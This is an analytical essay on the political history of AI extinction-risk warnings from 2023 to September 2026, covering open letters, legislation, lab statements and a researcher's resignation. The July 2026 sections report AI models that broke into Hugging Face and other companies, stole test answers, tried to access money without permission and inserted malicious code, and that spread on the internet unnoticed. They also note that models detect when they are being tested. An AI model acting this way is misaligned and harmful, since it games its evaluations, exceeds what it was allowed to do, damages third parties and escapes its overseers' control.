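Geoffrey Hinton was harder to ridicule. On 1 May, *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google. He told the paper he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House.

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence Altman wrote in 2015 that described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Like the officials of 2016, Blumenthal then turned from extinction to employment. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," he said, calling that his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness,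 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, and Altman replied that it was causing "significant harm to the world". He also asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The charity later explained that it had wanted to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the pause letter had proposed a specific policy. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action, which helps explain why the heads of three competing labs could all sign it.

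Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, took up the idea most enthusiastically. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good had worked during the war. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also founded an AI Safety Institute to test such models. In a speech the week before the summit, he had said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme cases, but told people not to lose sleep over it.

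### What changed on LessWrong

LessWrong itself changed as outsiders discovered the argument. A research team collected 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" on the site from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. In a sample of these posts, the team found two ways of writing about danger. Some posts dealt with what the team called abstract risk, and reasoned about future machines that nobody could control, such as one that takes the planet apart to make paperclips. Others dealt with tangible risk, meaning what people could already do with existing systems. One example was a report that anyone could remove the safety training from a freely available model for less than $200.

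To sort all the posts, the team wrote 32 typical sentences for each kind. They used a small language model to convert the sentences and posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the lists. A post's score for each kind was based 70 per cent on its closest match among the 32 sentences and 30 per cent on its average similarity to all of them. Three people also classified 40 of the posts by hand and then settled their disagreements. The program matched their final answers 85 per cent of the time, while any two of the people, working alone, had agreed about 80 per cent.

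The share of posts closer to tangible risk rose from 28.5 per cent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent in the year after. When the team excluded the posts that were hardest for the program to classify, the average post had moved 0.41 standard deviations towards tangible risk, a moderate change. The shift after GPT-4 was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and was no longer statistically significant when the team kept only the clearest cases.

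These figures suggest a change of emphasis rather than of subject, since about 60 per cent of posts were still closer to abstract risk. Comparing two years also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in those years, and the period "before GPT-4" includes three and a half months in which people were already using ChatGPT. The program had to assign every post to one of the two categories, even a technical post about neither. The team also concluded that the forum had not split into camps, because up to 94 per cent of authors had written posts of both kinds. That is hard to reconcile with their count of 454 authors and 901 posts before cleaning, because anyone who posted only once can have written only one kind.

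Still, while newspapers in the spring of 2023 were quoting LessWrong's founder about everyone on Earth dying, a growing share of posts on LessWrong were about malware and other misuse.

### The retreat of 2024 and early 2025

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Two of those three had ties to effective altruism, and many people in the industry blamed the movement for the dismissal, although the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not mentioned any danger from AI.

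Insiders kept warning about AI in 2024, while governments were moving away from their concerns. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to speak publicly about risks, including human extinction.

California came closest to acting with SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and they could have been sued if they neglected precautions and a catastrophe followed. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security,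 because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order, which Biden had signed two days before the Bletchley summit, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In February the governments that had met at Bletchley gathered again in Paris, where the French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

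The institute's new name is weaker evidence of a retreat than the other reversals. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers continued to study whether models might evade human control. The change in Washington was more substantial because the revoked order had placed legal duties on companies. In California, by contrast, the legislature had passed its bill, and only Governor Newsom's veto stopped it. Exactly a year later, he signed a narrower law.

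### Books, scenarios and a call for prohibition

Seven weeks after Vance's speech, on 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027". Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and was one of the 13 employees who signed the letter of June 2024. "AI 2027" describes, month by month, how an invented company automates its own AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion like the one Good had described. In one ending the company slows down in time, and in the other the machines kill nearly everyone in 2030. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read "AI 2027". In his Paris speech three months earlier he had dismissed worries about safety, but he was now discussing whether the United States could pause if China did not. He had still not become an advocate of regulation.

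In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title summarizes their argument, which they had rewritten for readers without technical knowledge. Reviews were mixed, and the book became a *New York Times* bestseller.

The Future of Life Institute followed in October with its third large open letter, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories within about a week, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right. It called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, but it was not a neutral judge, having published the one-sentence statement of 2023.

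At the same time, the institute released a poll in which about two in three US adults said that nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable. That condition is easy to agree with, and the answer is evidence of what people believe, not of how much the issue matters to them. Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Trump administration's AI policy, objected that the letter did not explain how a prohibition would work. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", replied that people had to agree on the aim before they would work out the details. The two letters of 2023 had differed on the same point.

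### From Sharma's letter to Claude Mythos

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is notable mostly because he had led the company's research on safeguards for about a year. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises, and that he might take a degree in poetry. He said that employees faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave no example. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Investors, meanwhile, were selling software shares that month because they feared that Anthropic's new office assistant, Claude Cowork, would put established companies out of business.

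In April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at hacking that it would give access only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. *AISN #73*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, cited *New York Times* reporting that Mythos had led the US administration to give up its hands-off policy on AI. The Commerce Department signed voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House also considered an executive order on overseeing powerful models, although the order reportedly would not have made testing compulsory.

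On 29 April Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for international cooperation on AI safety. Trump discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May, and said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". More than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter urging the government to vet every AI model before its release.

The newsletter's headline was "AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream", but officials mostly used "safety" in a narrower sense than alignment researchers did. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, which is a concern about people misusing models that follow instructions.

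Extinction remained an awkward subject. Musk was suing OpenAI that spring for abandoning its charitable mission, and he told the jury that in the worst case AI could kill everyone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called a break and, with the jury out of the room, told Musk and his lawyers, "You made your little statement." She instructed them not to mention extinction again, because the jury was there to decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken an agreement. After deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

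### July 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers, announced that an AI system operating on its own had broken into its computers. Days later OpenAI admitted that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing internally. They had stolen the answers to a test they were taking. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. They also broke into other companies' systems and exposed the data of a customer of yet another company.

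Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations, in at least one case as early as April, without anyone at Anthropic knowing. One model had tried to access money without permission and had put malicious code into a public software library.

The damage seems to have been limited, but nobody had told the models to do any of this, so the incidents were relevant to alignment in a way that Mythos had not been. OpenAI's models had pursued a good score, like the boat in CoastRunners, but this time they harmed other companies. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". Members of the House introduced one bill to let the government suspend models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and another to require that developers be able to shut down their systems. At an assembly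 of Nobel laureates, more than 200 participants called for efforts to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

Much of that month's attention to AI had little to do with alignment. On 18 July people in 42 states held 142 protests against data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. A survey in June had found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but people can think that because they worry about their jobs or power bills, not only because they fear extinction. In the industry, Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted a letter, signed by more than 50 companies, in favour of models that anyone can download and modify. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that concentrating power in a few hands would be a dangerous way to keep AI safe.

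On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, after which models could improve too fast for people to supervise. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had made this automation the turning point of the story they published 15 months earlier. The employees wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together, including ways to check that everyone kept to an agreement. Only 13 people had signed the employees' letter of 2024, some anonymously. The new signatories asked for less than those of the 2023 pause letter, since they proposed no date for a halt and no limit on the size of models.

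## The resignation of September 2026 and the two weeks after it

On Sunday 6 September 2026, less than six weeks after the employees' letter, OpenAI published two posts about using AI to speed up its own research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September.

### OpenAI's posts of 6 September

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported on the first post, which had no named author and consisted largely of figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of effort for every day a human worked, and the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents. The 3.1 days measure effort, although Kahn described them as research output, and agents can work for days without finding anything. OpenAI wrote that it now had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks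 under human direction, and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It admitted that it did not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the other post, an essay called "An Alien Mind". In a passage that Pedro (2026) quotes, he wrote that the time called for "extreme caution" and that he feared no one was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, but he thought broader measures were necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, took him to be asking for international coordination to hold developers to formal safety standards.

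In the preceding days, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Evidence had also emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A much more senior figure than Coxon had called for a slowdown two days before him, with these recent events to point to. Yet Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, credits Coxon with bringing the subject to the centre of conversation.

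### What Coxon claimed

Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and he left before any of his shares there had vested. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, replied on X that he was surprised anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer gave a shorter time than Coxon had and left out his years at OpenAI, but Coxon was new to Anthropic and his job was not alignment.

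He announced his resignation in seven posts on X. In the first he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He next warned of systems that would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire power and resources (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). He then wrote, in the sentence most news reports quoted, that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" that before the decade is out it "could kill us all". He added that executives toned this down for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

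paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blogger's account, quotes some of the later posts. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but raced anyway, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that the last stretch towards superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program that office workers use. Preventing that might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

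His best-known claim is about what AI developers believe. It is much weaker than a claim that AI will kill everyone, and he attached no probability to it. But he also gave *The Wall Street Journal* a forecast of his own, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (quoted in Parekh 2026, *AI*).

Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In an interview with Axios the day after he resigned, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would have to cut corners later. He thought some of his colleagues had an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing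 on.

He revealed no new incident or test result either. As evidence, he told Axios that models often detect when someone is testing them and that several had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, but both facts were already public. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. That complaint is fair for ordinary readers, but the proposal for a temporary ban gave legislators something to consider.

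### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and stressed that this was his personal view. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

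Hubinger's ten years run until 2036, while the decade in Coxon's post ends in 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* merged the two and reported that Anthropic's researchers were warning of destruction "this decade". The 10 per cent figure is a judgement, since there is no data from which to calculate it.

The problem Hubinger described was aligning a superintelligence, which nobody has built, so the estimate does not apply to the models Anthropic was selling that week. Someone can think today's models are safe to use and still fear what companies will build with their help. Hubinger's reply had 41 million views by 10 September.

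Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people inside Anthropic believed, but they offered no new evidence about whether those beliefs were correct.

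paddo argues that the story spread because the companies' own staff confirmed it, and names Pachocki among them. But Pachocki's words about "extreme caution" come from his essay, and Pedro had copied them out some 14 hours before Coxon posted anything. Anthropic's official statement, which it gave to CBS, was about its strong safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets.

### From X to the cover of *TIME*

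Reports disagree about the date of Coxon's post. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces it with a time stamp of 12:04 a.m. universal time on 9 September, which was 8:04 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in Washington. Newton puts the post on Monday, which the time stamp rules out. Every post on X has a number that encodes when it was posted, so the links in news reports show when Hubinger and several politicians posted.

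| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 September, about 7:46 p.m. | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes a report quoting Coxon |
| 8:04 p.m. | Coxon publishes his first post |
| 9:27 p.m. | Hubinger replies |
| Wednesday 9 September, 3:33 a.m. | The Next Web, a technology news site, reports the resignation and Hubinger's reply |
| 7:00 a.m. | Representative Anna Paulina Luna calls for a special session of Congress |
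| 10:35 a.m. | *Fortune* reports the resignation |
| 5:23 p.m. | PBS publishes a report by the Associated Press |
| Thursday 10 September, 11:59 a.m. | Senator Bernie Sanders promises a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Tuesday 15 September, 7:00 a.m. | *TIME* publishes its cover story online |

The times do not fit well with a story that spread from social media through the trade press and newspapers to television and reached legislators last. A national newspaper apparently came first, although the 18-minute lead comes from sceptics whom paddo cites without naming. paddo sees nothing unusual in it, since people who leave a company with a message often brief a newspaper in advance. Luna, a legislator, posted less than eleven hours after Coxon and more than three hours before *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported the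 resignation in *Fortune*. She could have learned of it from X, as many journalists did.

Television took up the story within two days. By 10 September it was dominating cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), and Senator Ted Cruz discussed it on the daytime talk show *The View*. *TIME*'s cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), appeared a week after the resignation. Dozens of members of Congress had responded by then.

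The view count rose quickly and then levelled off. Axios reported over 115 million views on 9 September, Newton 159 million on 10 September, and paddo 169 million on 13 September. Osterhout gave the same figure as paddo two days later. About two-thirds of these views came in the first day. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views.

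These figures are all for the first post, in which Coxon did not mention extinction. The post saying that AI "could kill us all" had 24.1 million views when Zeteo reproduced it on 10 September, roughly 15 per cent of the first post's total that day. Many people who read about extinction that week must have heard of it from Hubinger, news reports or other users rather than from Coxon's post.

### A crisis without a new accident

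Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described lawmakers "frantically seeking answers". An Anthropic researcher had resigned on 8 September and explained why, but no new harm from AI had prompted the alarm. The widely cited break-ins had taken place in July or earlier. Software run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included the resignation in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. In *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), the OECD justifies this partly by citing the researchers' work at leading AI companies.

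Little in the post was new to people who followed the subject closely. Newton, who writes about AI for a living and is engaged to an Anthropic employee, admits that it made little impression on him at first. He also notes, citing *The Washington Post*, that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk. He thinks the companies had changed more than the message had. Anthropic was now worth $965 billion, and its models had broken into real organisations.

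Employees of one AI company said that it did not know how to control what it was building. Within a day or two, politicians had to say publicly whether they trusted that company and a few others to do so. Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that nobody was describing an imminent threat, but it thought members of Congress should know what the developers feared.

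Others thought the alarm itself was the problem. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and recommended a reply by Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Sam Altman in 2023. The security experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* were more moderate. They argued that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight but not panic, a position that does not depend on any view about extinction.

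### What members of Congress proposed

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days, most of them Democrats. Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to convene a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, also an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders.

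Lieu also had a bill ready that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a person could turn it off. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, responded to the alarm by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for careful policymaking.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, went furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban companies from developing superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and direct the government to seek international agreements with the same aims. Newton writes that they had announced the bill earlier in the month. On 10 September, Sanders promised to introduce it soon.

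Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which cites Reuters. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless".

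Most of this began before Coxon resigned. Lieu and Moran already had their bill, Sanders and Casar had announced theirs, and Hawley was investigating events from July. The ideas of a special session and a select committee seem to have been new that week, and both were about where to discuss AI. In Kingdon's terms, the resignation drew attention to a problem that already had some policy proposals, though their sponsors disagreed about whether to stop the technology or only make it easier to switch off.

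The House leadership did very little. Solender reported on 11 September that the House would sit for just four more days before the November elections, all in the following week, and then recess for six weeks. Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but gave no sign of a broader effort on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had not decided whether to set up a select committee if his party won the majority. Some members disliked the idea because it might take business from existing committees. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, called AI "an enormous issue" and wanted it to be a priority in the next Congress, which would not meet until January.

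The top Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." People who brought extreme predictions to the lawmaker usually lost credibility with them. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because then their own staff wouldn't have to learn about AI. Support for the committee is therefore a poor measure of how many members believed the warning.

According to Hillary Clinton, her advisers feared in 2016 that talking about dangerous machines would lose her votes. Ten years later, this Democratic member of Congress thought the danger was exaggerated but insisted on anonymity when saying so. This is only one case, but it is some evidence that the Overton window had moved.

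### The White House, the Pentagon and British politicians

President Trump said on Thursday 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He was concerned that the United States might fall behind China, as WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings at a defence industry conference in Washington. He attributed them to a fear of data centres and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets, and said that competition and cooperation between companies and the government could keep the risks under control. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers. The dispute does not disprove his argument, but it gave him other reasons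 to reject a warning from Anthropic's staff.

Lichtenberg reports that in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Both responded within about two days, but neither could commit the government to anything.

### The lab chiefs call for a slowdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on Saturday 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It went online at 10:01 a.m. Washington time, based on the Dutch time given in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should check that they had. He was not calling for companies to stop training models.

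He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack had hurt nobody and cost little.

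Amodei also explained why he was asking for this now, though he thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

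He proposed to begin with "embedded evaluators". Each company would give an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access its employees have, so that the team could report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks on similar terms. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

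*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported on Monday 14 September that the heads of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had joined the call. Altman had already warned about the pace of AI in the days before Coxon resigned. Agreeing was easier for these leaders because each was asking for a slowdown that would bind competitors too.

"I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," Amodei told CNN on 13 September. paddo thinks they agree only on the diagnosis, since Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and Amodei ruled out a halt. paddo also objects that Anthropic would still choose its own pace, although Coxon had argued that private companies should not make such decisions. That objection is a little unfair to the essay, in which Amodei asked governments to impose the evaluators on every frontier company and to help set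 limits on progress. But those were requests, and Anthropic committed itself only to letting the evaluators in. They could report that the company was moving too fast, but they could not slow it down.

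## Why the subject stayed small

In 2022, roughly seven years after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking made headlines with their warnings, only about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. Some people who followed the subject in those years blame the specialists, who distrusted publicity and seldom sought it. Others blame AI researchers, journalists and officials for ridiculing or ignoring the warning. Still others think nothing went wrong, because until recently nobody had built an AI system that could pose the danger.

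### Specialists who distrusted publicity

In the summer of 2023, someone who had been reading LessWrong for ten years posted there for the first time, to ask why alignment researchers had been so unprepared for public attention. The poster wanted to know why nobody had spent the 2010s training spokespeople, writing for ordinary readers and getting allies into government, and why there were no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon". The poster admitted that this was obvious only in hindsight and did not want to blame anyone. Several people who replied had made the choices in question.

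Some of them explained that in the early 2000s, the common view on the forums was that building superintelligence depended far more on insight than on money or computers. A gifted programmer in a basement might find the right design and set off a very rapid intelligence explosion, which forum users called "foom". In that case, voters would get no warning from a series of ever stronger systems, and governments would have no company to regulate and no time to pass a law. The outcome would depend on whether somebody had already worked out how to give such a machine safe goals. The original poster had not known this, and conceded that public policy made little sense if "basement guy" was the person to worry about.

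The Singularity Institute acted on this view. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit, its best-known public event, and a month later it renamed itself MIRI and turned to mathematical research. In November 2018 MIRI announced it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because it feared some could help others build powerful AI sooner. These decisions are stronger evidence than anything in the 2023 thread, where people were explaining their own past conduct.

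Several people in the thread had also feared that a larger audience would make the discussion worse. One researcher had expected for years that alignment would go mainstream and that the quality of debate would then fall. He did not think he could prevent this, so he took a job at an AI company, where he could advise the people making important decisions. Another commenter called every newcomer to the field a liability, because clever or powerful recruits can do enormous damage by accident. The usual example was OpenAI, which Musk helped found in December 2015, a little over a year after he warned of "summoning the demon". Many alignment researchers think it sped up the race it was supposed to make safer.

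In mid-2022 a contest offered prizes for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk, and many LessWrong members objected that it was too much like political advocacy. One of the organizers thought norms against advocacy were fair for a research forum, but said they had discouraged people from doing work that many members by then considered necessary. The same organizer thought nearly all the entries were poor.

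The forums' private vocabulary also did some harm. They used "instrumental convergence" for a central step in the argument for extinction risk, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gather resources. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe). In the same survey, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The jargon may have hidden the reasoning from these experts, but most of them apparently became concerned without knowing the term.

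### Those who had tried

Some replies came from people who had done what the poster said nobody had done. One had cut back his technical research in 2022, before ChatGPT, to write for other experts and the public. He expected that by 2023 language models would do well enough on a broad test of knowledge to make Google fear for its search business, and he had noticed well-connected guests at a rich person's party becoming anxious about AI. He delayed one finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4. Another respondent had spent two and a half years leading the volunteers who built a website answering common questions, but agreed that the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep".

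Other commenters pointed to Rob Miles, who started a YouTube channel on AI safety in 2017, to Kelsey Piper, who began writing about the subject for the news site Vox in 2018, and to Jason Matheny's policy institute at Georgetown. A commenter who had moved to Washington knew 10 to 20 people working on AI policy there and had met perhaps 100. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks or in government, and few spent much time on LessWrong. The original poster concluded that they had been wrong to assume LessWrong had ever been the centre of the field.

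A former member of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford gave a more mundane reason for the lack of preparation, which was a shortage of staff time. Around 2019, people there foresaw that the quarrel between researchers worried about extinction and those worried about discrimination and other present harms might get much worse once the subject became popular. He proposed that the two sides attend each other's conferences and write papers using each other's terms, but when he asked, no one was free to work on this. The institute had dozens of topics that each deserved its own organisation, and each received about a fifth of one junior person's time. Toby Ord, one of its senior philosophers, was busy writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations later read, and the former member still thought this was a better use of Ord's time.

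A few hundred specialists could not have run a national campaign even if all of them had wanted one, so they cannot be blamed entirely for the subject staying small. But their staff and funding were growing, and MIRI sold its conference when it could have kept it. Limited resources and deliberate choices both contributed, though it is hard to tell from recollections how much each did.

One commenter rejected the question. He thought public communication since ChatGPT had gone "pretty dang well". Within months of the collapse of FTX, leading researchers had signed the statement on extinction, most large newspapers had run sympathetic articles and the British government was paying for safety research. He thought this obviously resulted from twenty years of groundwork, and said only people who considered anything short of a strict treaty worthless could call it a failure. He was right that the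 poster had set a high standard, but he did not show that the groundwork had caused the success, and ChatGPT could explain much of it.

### Researchers who dismissed the danger

The best-known dismissal of the subject came in March 2015, when Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that a problem may be possible in principle but too far in the future for anyone to do useful work on it. Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had been warning about AI since 2013, later answered that the comparison left out what the field was trying to do. He said its work was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

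Journalists at the time wanted to hear from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose approach to AI, deep learning, had begun to beat its rivals in 2012. All three played the danger down. Bengio soon conceded that a few people should think about it, and in 2023 he and Hinton signed the statement on extinction, while LeCun remained a critic. Russell's reputation helped less than might be expected. Many younger researchers associated him with "good old-fashioned AI", the older style of programming with logic and hand-written rules, and so did not consider him an authority on the systems they were building.

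By 2016 open mockery was becoming less common. An alignment researcher who was a student at the time remembers telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say this was cool and tell him about their own work. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing what he believed.

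The field's history gave academics a reason for this reserve. Funders had twice lost patience with AI after researchers promised too much, leading to periods known as "AI winters". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls that academics afterwards avoided speculating about the future and left it to futurists, who reasoned in the abstract. A young professor who talked about superhuman machines in 2014 would have sounded like the people whose promises had brought on the last winter. It is harder to find anyone who lost a post or a grant for such talk, and the evidence that speaking out damaged careers is mostly about how people felt. Hinton did wait until he had left Google to speak publicly about the risks, but the 1,171 employees of frontier labs who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) included Jakub Pachocki, who remained OpenAI's chief scientist.

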